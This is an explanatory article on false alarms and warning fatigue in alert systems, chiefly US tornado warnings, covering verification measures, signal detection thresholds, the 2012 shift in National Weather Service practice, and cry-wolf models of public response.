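# False alarms and warning fatigue in technical alert systems

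## What counts as a false alarm, and how is the number of them measured?

A false alarm is a warning of an event that then fails to happen within the stated area and time. Every alert system that acts on uncertain evidence produces some. Tornado forecasters see rotation on radar before they can know whether it will reach the ground, and earthquake networks have to estimate the size of a shock from its first seconds. Anyone who must decide when to announce that an AI system has reached, or may have reached, a level of ability defined in advance as dangerous faces a similar problem. Waiting for certainty would make the warnings useless, so some will be false alarms. The usual worry is that people who have experienced several false alarms will stop listening to warnings.

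It is hard to study whether false alarms make people respond less to later warnings without first counting the false alarms. Counting them is not simple. Meteorologists have argued about how to do it since the 1880s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Four outcomes and three measures

A yes-or-no warning has four possible outcomes. A hit is a warning followed by the event, and a miss is an event without a warning. A false alarm is a warning without an event. The fourth outcome, no warning and no event, is a correct silence, which forecasters also call a "correct negative" or "correct null".

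Suppose forecasters watch 1,000 threatening storms, of which 100 produce tornadoes. They issue warnings for 66 of those 100 and for 191 of the storms that produce none.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 66 hits | 191 false alarms | 257 |
| No warning | 34 misses | 709 correct silences | 743 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Three measures come out of this table, and the guide to forecast verification published by the Australian weather research body CAWCR defines them in the standard way:

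- Probability of detection = hits / (hits + misses) = 66 / 100 = 66%
- False alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms) = 191 / 257 = 74%
- False alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct silences) = 191 / 900 = 21%

The probability of detection is also called sensitivity, and the false alarm rate is also called the probability of false detection. The storms are invented, but the proportions are close to real ones. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) reports that between 61% and 70% of American tornadoes had advance warning in each year from 2008 to 2011, with a false alarm ratio of about 75%. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of tornado warnings over five years were false.

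### Why 74% and 21% describe the same forecasters

The false alarm ratio divides the 191 false alarms by the number of warnings, which gives the chance that a warning will be false. The false alarm rate divides the same 191 by the number of storms that produced no tornado, which gives the chance that such a storm will trigger a warning. The ratio is what someone who has just heard a siren wants to know, while an engineer comparing two radars will usually want the rate, together with the probability of detection.

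When events are rare the two figures drift apart, because the false alarms come out of a much larger pool than the hits do. In the example there are nine harmless storms for every dangerous one. The forecasters correctly stay silent about 79% of the harmless ones, which sounds respectable, but the remaining 21% of 900 storms is still almost three times as many as 66% of 100. In general:

false alarms / hits = (non-events / events) × (false alarm rate / probability of detection)

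With the numbers above this is 9 × (0.212 / 0.66), or about 2.9 false alarms for each hit.

Even if the forecasters stay equally good, with the same 66% and 21%, the false alarm ratio changes with the base rate, meaning how often a threatening storm produces a tornado. If one storm in a hundred produces a tornado, the ratio rises to 97%. If half of them do, it falls to 24%. This is why CAWCR describes the ratio as very sensitive to the frequency of the event, and why a high ratio alone is poor evidence of careless forecasting.

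Two other sets of figures show the same thing. The first row below covers a made-up year of daily rain forecasts from CAWCR's guide. The last row covers real tornado forecasts that J. P. Finley made in 1884. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* lists 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct silences for them.

| | Base rate | Probability of detection | False alarm ratio | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
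| Daily rain | 29% | 78% | 32% | 15% |
| 1,000 threatening storms | 10% | 66% | 74% | 21% |
| Finley's tornado forecasts | 1.8% | 55% | 72% | 2.6% |

Finley's false alarm ratio is almost the same as the ratio for the 1,000 storms, but his false alarm rate is about an eighth as high. Neither figure alone shows who was the better forecaster.

Plain accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were right, does not measure false alarms. Finley's tornado forecasts scored 96.6% on it, but a critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. When an event is rare, correct forecasts of no event make up most of the score. A claim like "our alert system is 97% accurate" is therefore nearly worthless without the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct forecasts of no event.

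### Two names that people mix up

The "false alarm ratio" and the "false alarm rate" are different quantities with similar names, and even specialists confuse them. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrects an earlier article in which the same researchers had written "rate" where they meant "ratio". They also checked 26 articles that used the terms in American Meteorological Society journals between 2001 and 2007, and 10 (38%) departed from the accepted definitions. Part of the confusion is historical. Authors were already using the terms differently in 1965, and Glahn (2004) describes "false alarm rate" as coming to prominence in meteorology along with signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise.

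The correction recommends "probability of false alarm" for the ratio and "probability of false detection" for the rate, but these terms are hardly easier to tell apart. More usefully, it also recommends that authors state how they calculated the figure, because readers can't interpret a "false alarm rate of 74%" without knowing what the author divided by.

### The number that nobody has

A major practical advantage of the false alarm ratio is that it doesn't require a count of correct silences. No such count exists for tornado warnings. A forecaster who issues no warning is, in a sense, forecasting "no tornado" at every moment and for every place, and Glahn (2005) notes that nobody knows how many of these silent forecasts there are. Glahn cites two proposed rules for counting them. One counts a forecast every ten minutes whenever radar shows storm tops above 40,000 feet, and the other divides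 the map into a grid and treats each hour separately. Different rules give different totals, and so different false alarm rates for the same warnings.

Brooks and Correia fill the gap by assuming that one in ten of the situations in which a forecaster seriously considers a warning produces a tornado. They call the value arbitrary, though they think it unlikely to be as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.2. The 1,000-storm example uses the same assumption, and its false alarm rate depends on it. With the same 100 tornadoes, 66 hits and 191 false alarms, a base rate of 0.05 would mean 2,000 storms and a false alarm rate of 10%. A base rate of 0.2 would mean 500 storms and a false alarm rate of 48%. The false alarm ratio is 74% in both cases.

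Glahn also objected to an earlier paper by Brooks that used the same assumption. Glahn argued that the base rate among "difficult" situations might change over the years as better science turns hard cases into easy ones, and that an analyst who holds it fixed could mistake this for a change in how readily forecasters warn. The objection seems right to me for the false alarm rate, but it doesn't affect the false alarm ratio.

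### Near misses and other hard cases

The American National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if it is "unverified", meaning that no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in force. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, report that the agency met its goal of a false alarm ratio of at most 71% in 9 of 12 years, but missed its detection goal of at least 72% in all 12. Both measures depend on decisions about individual storms, some of which are not clear-cut.

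Under the scoring described in Stumpf and Smith's *New Warning Verification Techniques for FACETs*, a tornado that touches down a mile outside the warned area produces two errors, even though the forecast was very nearly right. The tornado is a miss because it fell outside the area, and the warning is a false alarm because no tornado fell inside it. A huge warned area with a single tornado in one corner scores as a hit, although almost everyone in it saw nothing. Forecasters could therefore improve their scores by drawing larger areas.

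The rules for counting false alarms have also changed. Until October 2007, warnings covered whole counties, and each county without its own storm report counted as a false alarm. Since then, forecasters have drawn the warning area around the storm, and one report anywhere inside it is enough to avoid a false alarm, according to *Warning Verification Pitfalls Explained* (2011) by the National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL), a US government research centre.

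Scorers must also decide whether a warning issued when the tornado is already on the ground counts as a hit. Brooks and Correia report that in 2016 about 50% of tornadoes had a warning beforehand, and another 14% got one while they were in progress. Counting the late warnings as hits gives a probability of detection of 64%. Under that rule, a system that never warned of a tornado until after it had formed could score 100%. The current official measure splits each tornado into one-minute segments, so a late warning earns partial credit.

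Unseen tornadoes can also distort the count of false alarms. The National Weather Service's *Verification* (2022) describes matching warnings to instrument readings and spotters' reports, but sparsely populated areas may have neither. If a tornado goes unseen inside a warned area, a correct warning is counted as a false alarm, and if it goes unseen outside one, a miss is counted as a correct decision not to warn. Glahn adds that staff search harder where they expected a tornado, so the two errors may not cancel out.

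The term "near miss" is itself ambiguous. Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London, uses it for an event that came without a warning and could have done harm but did not. That definition does not cover a tornado just outside the warned area, where people living nearby may reasonably feel that the warning was right. Members of the public also vary widely in what they call a false alarm. No scoring rule will satisfy everyone, but comparisons between years, places or systems should use the same one.

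### Three kinds of false alarm

False alarms differ a good deal in their causes, but most discussion treats them as interchangeable, and the false alarm ratio counts them all together.

Some false alarms are reasonable forecasts that did not come true, as when a storm is rotating and conditions favour a tornado but none forms. Mackie argues that an event's failure to happen does not falsify a properly constructed warning, any more than a house that never burns down makes its fire insurance a mistake. The comparison is fair for a single warning but is a weaker defence of a long series. If forecasters say "50% likely" a hundred times and the event follows only twice, something is wrong with the forecasts, however sensible each one looked.

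Other false alarms come from faults in detectors or software. Radar can produce artefacts that look like rotation in a storm, and a forecaster who acts on one is reasoning correctly from bad evidence. The rest come from human error, when somebody sends an alert that no evidence supported, as happened with the missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018.

The distinction matters because each kind of false alarm needs a different fix. Forecasters can reduce the number of reasonable forecasts that fail by requiring more evidence before they warn, or by finding better evidence. A faulty detector needs to be repaired or checked against a second detector. Mistakes in sending call for changes to screens, procedures and training, since requiring more evidence of an incoming missile would not stop an employee from choosing the wrong item on a menu. Combining the causes also makes the false alarm ratio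 misleading for systems that rarely send alerts. If a system has sent only one alert, and sent it by mistake, its ratio is 100% however good its sensors are.

### Cry-wolf effect, warning fatigue and complacency

Writers on warnings use several terms for the harm that false alarms might do, often interchangeably, but three of them should be distinguished.

The cry-wolf effect is a weaker response to a warning because earlier warnings proved false. It depends on people noticing that those warnings were false and trusting new ones less as a result. They may not notice. Trainor and colleagues point out that no official channel tells the American public afterwards that a tornado warning was a false alarm, or why, so people have to keep their own count.

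Warning fatigue is a weaker response to warnings because they are frequent or tiring to obey, whether or not they were false. Someone woken by a siren for the fifth time in a month may believe the warning and still stay in bed. This is easily confused with crying wolf. *The Problem of False Alarms* (Schneier, 2012) quotes a writer named Smith, who blames "false alarms" for numbing the residents of Joplin, Missouri, in a passage on the 2011 tornado there. Smith is complaining about sirens that sounded across a whole county when the warning covered a small part of it, sirens for hail and strong winds, and sirens for tornadoes that forecasters had wrongly detected. Only the sirens for wrongly detected tornadoes were false alarms in the strict sense, since the hail, for example, was real.

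Complacency is the most confusing of the three words. Trainor and colleagues use "complacent" for people who have stopped responding after too many false alarms, which is the cry-wolf effect. The word is more useful for a different failing, in which people trust the system too much and assume they are safe whenever it gives no warning. In the 1,000-storm example, 34 of the 100 tornadoes arrive without a warning. A family that never looks at the sky because the siren has not sounded is complacent in this sense, even if it has never heard a false alarm.

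The cry-wolf effect, warning fatigue and complacency call for different remedies. For the cry-wolf effect, the remedy is to make warnings more accurate or explain why a particular warning was a false alarm. For fatigue, it would help to warn smaller areas, use the tornado siren only for tornadoes, or ask people to do less each time. Cutting the false alarm ratio to zero would do little for a town tired of warnings that were all correct. For complacency, the remedy is to tell people plainly how many events the system misses. These remedies can also work against each other. The quickest way to reduce false alarms is to issue fewer warnings, but some of the dropped warnings would have been correct, so more tornadoes would arrive without warning.

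## How does a threshold trade false alarms against missed events?

Raising the threshold for issuing tornado warnings reduces false alarms but increases missed tornadoes. How many more tornadoes are missed for each false alarm avoided depends on how well the evidence separates dangerous storms from harmless ones, and on where the threshold is already set. Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate this tradeoff. It also shows that every threshold implies a judgement, usually unstated, about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

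### Two overlapping curves

The theory treats a forecaster as if they combined everything known about a storm, from the rotation on radar to the humidity near the ground, into one number for the strength of the evidence. Nobody does this in practice, but the theory needs only that some storms look more threatening than others. In the earlier example, the numbers for the 900 harmless storms form a bell curve. The scale is arbitrary, so this curve can be centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The numbers for the 100 storms that produce tornadoes form another bell curve further to the right, because those storms look worse on average. The simplest version of the theory gives both curves the same width.

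The discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The example uses a d′ of 1.2, within the range of 1 to 1.35 that Brooks and Correia give for American tornado warnings from 2008 to 2011. At that distance the curves overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen tornadic storm would show stronger evidence than a randomly chosen harmless one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

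The threshold is a vertical cut through both curves. Every storm to the right of it gets a warning. With the cut at 0.8, the share of each curve that lies to the right follows from the standard table of the bell curve, written Φ:

- Probability of detection = Φ(d′ − cut) = Φ(0.4) = 65.5%
- False alarm rate = Φ(−cut) = Φ(−0.8) = 21.2%

These are the 66 hits and 191 false alarms of the earlier example.

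### Moving the cut

If the forecaster raises the threshold by requiring more evidence before issuing a warning, both correct warnings and false alarms become rarer, even though the storms and the radar haven't changed.

| Cut | Tornadoes warned of (out of 100) | False alarms (out of 900) | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 88 | 450 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 76 | 278 | 79% |
| 0.8 | 66 | 191 | 74% |
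| 1.1 | 54 | 122 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 38 | 60 | 61% |
| 2.0 | 21 | 20 | 49% |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1.1 removes more than a third of the false alarms, but it also lowers the probability of detection from 66% to 54%. Because hits are lost along with false alarms, the false alarm ratio falls only from 74% to 69%. Brooks (2020), in *The Relationship Between ROC, Performance, and the Quality-Decision Threshold Diagrams*, describes this as typical of rare events: the probability of detection is sensitive to the threshold and the false alarm ratio is not. An agency that raises its threshold to meet a target for the false alarm ratio will therefore miss many more events for a small improvement in the ratio.

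The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cut. It runs from the corner where the forecaster never warns to the one where the forecaster always warns. Changing the threshold only moves the forecaster along this curve. Reaching a better curve requires better evidence, which could come from a new radar or a better understanding of storms. If d′ rose from 1.2 to 1.6, a forecaster with the cut at 1.1 would detect 69% of tornadoes with a false alarm ratio of 64%, better than the original cut on both measures.

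This makes it possible to check whether a target is realistic. Brooks cites a goal, proposed in the early 2000s, of 80% detection with a false alarm ratio of 50%. If one storm in ten produces a tornado, meeting that goal would take a d′ of about 2.2, nearly double the example's. Brooks also quotes an assertion that current science left no excuse for a false alarm ratio above 25%. At a d′ of 1.2, forecasters could reach 25% only by warning of about four in every hundred tornadoes.

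### Which cut is best?

The ROC curve shows what is possible. Choosing a point on it takes some view of what the errors cost.

Suppose that the evidence about a particular storm puts the probability of a tornado at P. A warning has an expected cost of (1 − P) × the cost of a false alarm, and silence has an expected cost of P × the cost of a miss. Warning is the cheaper choice when

P / (1 − P) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

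Brooks gives the same rule in another form: act if P exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. To turn it into a cut, the forecaster needs to know how P depends on the evidence, and Bayes' rule supplies that. The odds of a tornado after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here p is the base rate, and the likelihood ratio is the height of the tornado curve divided by the height of the harmless curve at that point. The rule becomes:

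warn when the likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

With two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at the cut is e^(d′ × cut − d′²/2), which is 1.27 at a cut of 0.8 and 1.82 at a cut of 1.1. Since p is 0.1, the factor (1 − p) / p is 9. A cut of 0.8 is therefore best only for a forecaster who considers a miss about 7 times as bad as a false alarm (9 / 1.27), and a cut of 1.1 only for one who considers it about 5 times as bad (9 / 1.82).

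Counting storms leads to the same conclusion. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1.1 avoids 69 false alarms but misses 12 more tornadoes, which is about six fewer false alarms for each additional miss. The higher threshold is therefore better only for someone who considers a miss less than about six times as bad as a false alarm.

If forecasters treated the two errors as equally bad, they would set the threshold at about 2.4 and warn of only 11 tornadoes in 100. To warn of even half of all tornadoes, they would have to treat a miss as more than four times as bad as a false alarm. When the evidence is this weak, a fairly modest concern about misses produces a false alarm ratio of roughly 74%, so a ratio that high is not by itself a sign of incompetence.

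With the threshold at 0.8, 26% of all warnings come true, but a storm that only just reaches the threshold has a 12% chance of producing a tornado. Raising the threshold drops these marginal storms first, so it avoids more false alarms for each missed tornado than the overall ratio suggests.

In Brooks's general version of the rule, the cost of a miss is only the extra harm compared with a hit. A tornado destroys the same houses with or without a warning, so this cost includes only the harm that people could have avoided with notice. Similarly, the cost of a false alarm is the extra cost compared with having no warning and no tornado, including any loss of trust. Brooks and Correia know of no work that estimates these costs for tornado warnings. The figures of 7 and 5 are therefore the values that would make the forecasters' behaviour sensible if the base rate and d′ are right, not anyone's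 policy.

The best cut also depends on the base rate, so it should move when events become more or less likely. The Weather Service issues a tornado "watch" over a wide area when conditions favour tornadoes. Suppose that under a watch one threatening storm in five produces a tornado, instead of one in ten. If a miss is still seven times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut falls from 0.8 to about 0.1, detection rises from 66% to 86%, and the false alarm ratio falls from 74% to 68%. *Evaluation of NWS Watch and Warning Performance*, a conference paper using warnings from 1997 to 2007, reports the same pattern, with much higher detection and a slightly lower share of false alarms under a watch. Forecasters seem to lower their threshold when they have reason to expect tornadoes, as they should under the rule.

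The theory is a simplification. Tornadic storms may vary more than harmless ones, in which case the curves have different widths and the ROC curve becomes lopsided. There is also no single national threshold, so a national figure is an average over many forecasters' habits. Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues (2025), in *Possible Influences on National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, note that the influences on warning decisions vary greatly between forecasters and environments.

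### The American threshold in 2012

In May 2011, at the end of a destructive spring, a tornado struck Joplin, Missouri. Schneier quotes a complaint that years of needless sirens had trained the town's residents not to act. Official reviews of that spring's tornadoes followed, along with calls for fewer false alarms. Brooks and Correia examined warnings from 1986 to 2016 to infer what the Weather Service valued at different times, and found a sharp break in 2012.

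| Year | Warned before touchdown | Warned only while in progress | Never warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26.2% | 7.7% | 66.1% |
| 1996 | 50.8% | 8.4% | 40.8% |
| 2002 | 67.2% | 8.6% | 24.2% |
| 2011 | 70.1% | 8.5% | 21.4% |
| 2012 | 62.5% | 11.6% | 26.0% |
| 2013 | 52.8% | 11.9% | 35.3% |
| 2014 | 46.9% | 11.7% | 41.3% |
| 2015 | 52.5% | 12.6% | 34.9% |
| 2016 | 50.2% | 13.9% | 35.8% |

The false alarm ratio fell, but so did the share of tornadoes warned in advance, from an average of 66% in 2008–2011 to 51% in 2013–2016. With roughly 1,400 tornadoes a year, that is about 200 more each year that arrived before any warning. For tornadoes with advance warning, lead time averaged 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011, with no real trend, and 15.6 minutes from 2012 to 2016. The share of tornadoes that got a warning only after touchdown jumped, as one would expect if forecasters were waiting for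 firmer evidence.

Signal detection theory helps distinguish this change from earlier ones. In the early 1990s the Weather Service moved onto a better ROC curve, most likely because of its new Doppler radars. In the late 1990s it moved along that curve towards more warnings, which greatly increased detection with only a small rise in false alarms. Glahn, though sceptical of this kind of analysis, also shows the number of warnings climbing notably from 1995. Discrimination improved again in the early 2000s. The years after 2012 lie on much the same curve as the years just before, but closer to the corner where no warnings are issued. Forecasters had apparently become no better or worse at telling storms apart, but had begun to require more evidence before issuing a warning.

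At a d′ of 1.2, a fall in detection from 66% to 51% should reduce the false alarm ratio from 74% to about 68%. It would also mean that forecasters were treating a miss as about four and a half times as bad as a false alarm, down from seven times.

A change in the weather probably doesn't explain these figures, although the later years did have fewer tornadoes. The mix of strong and weak tornadoes was similar in both periods, and Brooks and Correia estimate that the difference in mix accounted for less than a tenth of the fall in detection. Earlier research had also found fewer misses and fewer false alarms on days with major outbreaks, so quieter years should have brought lower detection and a higher false alarm ratio. Instead, both measures fell. The same agency's severe thunderstorm warnings, which weren't under the same pressure over false alarms, barely changed in performance in 2012.

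Tornado warnings also became shorter, which makes the change harder to interpret. The default length went from 45 minutes to 30, and the average warning was about 4 minutes shorter than expected from the previous trend. Some of the lost detection and lead time must come from this. A tornado that forms 40 minutes after the warning is a hit under the old default but may be a miss under the new one. But shorter warnings alone should raise the false alarm ratio, because each leaves less time for a tornado to appear. The fall in the ratio is therefore better evidence of a higher threshold than the fall in detection. Brooks and Correia also consider the threshold the more important of the two causes.

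Their finding of unchanged skill assumes that one difficult situation in ten produces a tornado. The estimate of d′ is very sensitive to this base rate. With the example's hits and false alarms, a base rate of 5% implies a d′ of about 1.7, and a base rate of 20% implies about 0.5. Glahn's objection that the base rate may drift over the years applies here too, but a change in the base rate could explain 2012 only if it happened abruptly in a single year and affected tornadoes but not thunderstorms. The simultaneous fall in detection and in the false alarm ratio doesn't depend on the assumed base rate.

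### Most of the lost warnings were for weak tornadoes

The drop in detection after 2011 was largest for tornadoes rated EF0 and EF1, the lowest ratings on the Enhanced Fujita scale, which rates tornadoes by their damage from EF0 to EF5. For many years after 2000, forecasters gave advance warning of about 90% of tornadoes rated 3 and 60% to 70% of those rated 0 or 1. After 2011, detection of EF0 tornadoes fell below 60%.

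Raising a threshold can reduce detection of weak events more than detection of strong ones. Suppose that strong tornadoes have a d′ of 2.1 and weak ones a d′ of 1.1. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1.1 lowers detection from 90% to 84% for strong tornadoes and from 62% to 50% for weak ones. The drop is larger for weak tornadoes because much of the evidence for them lies close to the threshold, while most of the evidence for strong tornadoes lies well above it.

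The fall from 66% to 51% therefore overstates the harm. Of the 1,400 tornadoes in an average year, about 1,170 are rated EF0 or EF1 and do light to moderate damage, and only 44 are rated EF3 or higher. Fewer than 1.5% kill anyone. In the talk *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*, Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) of the Weather Service object that the official targets ignore a tornado's intensity. Under those targets, missing a brief tornado in an empty field counts the same as missing one heading for a town.

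The harm from the lost lead time is also uncertain. Brooks and Correia cite work by Simmons and Sutter in which longer lead times were associated with fewer deaths up to about 15 minutes, with little or no benefit beyond that. The average lead time falls from 18.8 to 15.6 minutes, which is still just above that point, but many individual warnings fall below it.

### Targets that no threshold can meet together

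In July 2025 the inspector general of the US Department of Commerce, which oversees the Weather Service, published the evaluation by Bewley and colleagues. The Weather Service has targets for detection (at least 72%), the false alarm ratio (at most 71%) and lead time (at least 13 minutes). It had missed the detection and lead time targets every year since the 2011 fiscal year. The evaluators' data run to 2022, so the pattern lasted well beyond the period that Brooks and Correia studied. Staff acknowledged the decline in interviews. The evaluators could not establish its cause, but noted that Brooks and Correia's explanation was consistent with the figures. Neither account cites a published order to raise the threshold, so the most that can be said is that the Weather Service appears to have raised it.

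The ROC curve helps explain why the agency met its false alarm target but missed its detection target. With a d′ of 1.2 and a base rate of 0.1, a forecaster who just meets the false alarm target detects about 58% of tornadoes, while one who just meets the detection target has a false alarm ratio of about 77%. Meeting both would take a d′ of about 1.4, slightly above the range Brooks and Correia estimated. The comparison is rough, since the official detection figure gives partial credit for late warnings, but it suggests that the agency has been choosing which target to miss. For this reason, Brooks and Correia recommend setting detection and false alarm goals together.

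Since 2008 the Weather Service has averaged lead time over every minute of a tornado's life, while telling the public that the figure is the time between the warning and the tornado. Bewley and colleagues describe a 16-minute tornado near Dallas in December 2022 that was on the ground for 7 minutes before the warning came. Its lead time was zero by the public definition but 2.65 minutes by the official method. Across all tornadoes, the official method made performance look 12%, or 0.85 minutes, better. It also obscures the fact that the agency has met its lead-time goal for tornadoes rated EF3 or higher since 2008.

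The evaluators found that the Weather Service had no data on how the public responded to its messages, which is the most serious gap. Officials said they lacked the staff and resources for a formal measure, and a planned survey of emergency managers and other partners was not designed to show what the public did. Over a decade, the agency had apparently accepted thousands fewer advance warnings, partly so that people would take the remaining ones more seriously, but it had no way to find out whether they did. In its reply, NOAA, the agency's parent body, agreed to assess its communication with the public and said it would consider a decision-theoretic evaluation of the warning system that looks at all the measures together.

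### How much more would people have to respond?

The cost rule assumes that warnings work equally well at every threshold. But if false alarms make people ignore warnings, a higher threshold might protect more people even though it misses more tornadoes.

In the example, the number of people protected is proportional to the share of tornadoes with a warning multiplied by the share of people who respond. Raising the cut from 0.8 to 1.1 reduces the share of tornadoes with a warning from 0.655 to 0.540. The higher cut therefore protects more people only if the share who respond grows by a factor of more than 0.655 / 0.540 = 1.21. If half the public took shelter before, about 61% would have to do so afterwards. If more than 82% already took shelter, the higher cut would protect fewer people even if everyone responded.

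That would be a large effect for a five-point fall in the false alarm ratio. Starting from a response of 50%, each one-point fall would have to raise response by about two percentage points, which is the figure to compare with the surveys of sheltering. Even if response rose in strict proportion to the share of warnings that come true, the increase would be slightly too small, because that share rises from 25.6% to 30.7%, a factor of 1.20.

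This calculation includes only the benefit of protection. A higher threshold also spares people from sheltering unnecessarily, so the response has to grow less when sheltering is more burdensome. If sheltering from a tornado prevents 20 times as much harm as it causes, the response has to grow by about 17%, and if it prevents 10 times as much, the response has to grow by about 10%. But a higher threshold also leads to more missed tornadoes, which may damage trust as well.

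### Roulston and Smith's intolerant villagers

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, choose a threshold that accounts for people ignoring warnings after false alarms. In their version of the fable, six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, every time they run up the hill, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each. Responding costs $60 and the possible loss is $600, so the cost–loss ratio, c, is 0.1. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and the villagers should tolerate a false alarm ratio that could approach 90%, but in the story they give up after two or three false alarms.

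To represent such villagers, the model has a compliance rate, q, the probability that people act on a warning. Acting costs C and prevents the loss L. When the chance of the event is P, the expected cost is PL without a warning and qC + (1 − q)PL with one. Forecasters warn whenever P is above a threshold w. If every value of P from 0 to 1 is equally common, the average cost as a fraction of L is

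J = 1/2 + qc(1 − w) − q(1 − w²)/2

If q is a constant, the best threshold is w = c, the ordinary cost–loss answer. This holds even when q is low, so a public that ignores half of all warnings regardless of their record gives no reason to change the threshold. What matters is whether the threshold affects compliance. Roulston and Smith first try the simplest possible link, q = w, so that people respond more when forecasters warn only on strong evidence. The best threshold then becomes

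w = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)] / 3

As the cost of acting approaches zero, this threshold approaches 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the ordinary rule would put it close to zero. With c = 0.01, warnings at the 58% threshold prevent about 38% of the average loss, while warnings at a 1% threshold prevent about 1%, because almost nobody acts on them. The British Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks much too high under the ordinary rule. Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify it.

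The more general version adds two parameters. One sets how rare confident forecasts are. The other, λ, sets how intolerant people are of false alarms, through q = w^λ. At λ = 0 everyone always complies, and as λ grows, compliance falls faster when forecasters lower the threshold. Adjusting the threshold helps most when confident forecasts are common and people are only slightly intolerant of false alarms. With c = 0.01 and λ near 0.2, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts the average cost by more than half. With c = 0.1 the largest saving is about 30%, and with c = 0.5 adjusting the threshold saves very little.

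The benefit falls below 5% when events are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. In the model, these people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur, so no threshold helps much. Roulston and Smith place the Met Office's extreme weather warnings roughly in this category. The model may therefore explain the 60% threshold but also imply that it achieved little.

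The weakest part of Roulston and Smith's model is the link between threshold and compliance, which they call poorly understood. In their simplest case, a threshold of zero gives a false alarm ratio of only 50%, yet nobody complies. American tornado warnings have a ratio of about 75%, and some people still take shelter. In the general version, compliance depends only on the threshold. But people who reacted to false alarms would react to the ratio they experienced, which also depends on how rare the event is.

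They prefer that forecasters publish probabilities and let the people affected decide what to do. They argue that a warning without a probability depends on guesses about how much those people could lose and how many false alarms they will tolerate. The argument is sound but limited, because someone still has to decide when to sound a siren.

### Trust that rises and falls

In Roulston and Smith's model, compliance depends only on the threshold. They mention that it might also depend on recent false alarms, which would make the best threshold change over time. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) simulates something close to this for a riverside town.

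Each year the model draws a maximum river flow at random. If the flow is higher than the levee, there is a flood. Forecasters estimate the probability of a flood imperfectly and warn if it exceeds their threshold. The damage after a correct warning depends on how prepared the town is, on a scale from 0 to 1:

damage with a warning = damage without a warning × 0.2^preparedness

preparedness = ½ × memory + ½ × trust

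A fully prepared town suffers 20% of the damage an unprepared one would, and a half-prepared town about 45%. Memory of past floods rises with each damaging flood and otherwise fades, halving in about 25 years. Trust rises by 0.1 after a hit and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a miss, within limits of 0 and 1. It stays the same when the system correctly gives no warning.

In one simulated run, a series of false alarms between years 430 and 440 reduces trust in the warnings. When a severe flood hits in year 452, the warning is correct, but the town suffers more damage than in an earlier model by Girons Lopez and colleagues, where preparedness depends on memory alone.

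In the earlier model, if protective action cost nothing, the best policy was to warn at the slightest chance of a flood, however poor the forecasts. Avoiding that result required assuming that protection costs about as much as the flood damage itself, whereas one empirical estimate puts the cost at about 2% of the damage that action can avoid. In the newer model, the best threshold is fairly high even when action is free, because each false alarm leaves the town trusting its forecasters less when the next real flood comes. Sawada and colleagues call this an "implicit cost".

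Adding trust to the model changes little behind low levees, where floods are frequent enough that people remember them and forecasters have many chances to prove themselves. The choice of threshold makes a much larger difference to the damage behind high levees, because memory fades between floods and there are few correct warnings to offset a run of false alarms.

Better forecasting also makes public attitudes more important to the choice of threshold. Sawada and colleagues compared towns where a false alarm reduced trust by 0.8, eight times the usual penalty, with towns where a miss did. Forecasters needed a relatively high threshold where false alarms did more harm, and the gap between the best thresholds for the two kinds of town widened as forecasts improved. When forecasts are poor, only a narrow band of thresholds performs tolerably, whatever people think of the forecasters, so there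 is less room to adjust for public attitudes.

The numbers for trust are assumptions. When trust rises and falls in equal steps of 0.1, it grows over time only if hits outnumber false alarms and misses combined. The tornado forecasters in the example have 66 hits and 225 errors, so in this model trust in them would fall to zero and mostly stay there. Real trust presumably recovers in other ways, and Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that education and other social activity affect it. They also say that data do not fully support their equation for trust, and that there is no systematic econometric study of the cry-wolf effect for floods.

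Both models assume that people respond less after false alarms and then calculate what forecasters should do, so neither is evidence for that assumption. Their high thresholds resemble the ones that agencies use, but as Sawada and colleagues concede, this shows at most that forecasters believe in the cry-wolf effect.

In simulations by Sawada and colleagues, moderate changes to the threshold barely affect losses when it is near its best value. If a country's forecasters are already close to that value, comparing regions with higher and lower false alarm ratios may show little or no difference, even where the cry-wolf effect is real. Sawada and colleagues recommend tracking how behaviour changes over time after particular hits and false alarms, which is slower and more expensive.

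## What do experiments and workplaces show about people who receive many false alarms?

Roulston and Smith and Sawada and colleagues all assumed that false alarms make people respond less to later warnings. Psychologists have tested this assumption by giving people alarms of known quality and recording what they do. False alarms usually weaken the response, but the effect ranges from nearly total to barely measurable. It depends a great deal on whether people can check an alarm before acting on it and on how busy they are.

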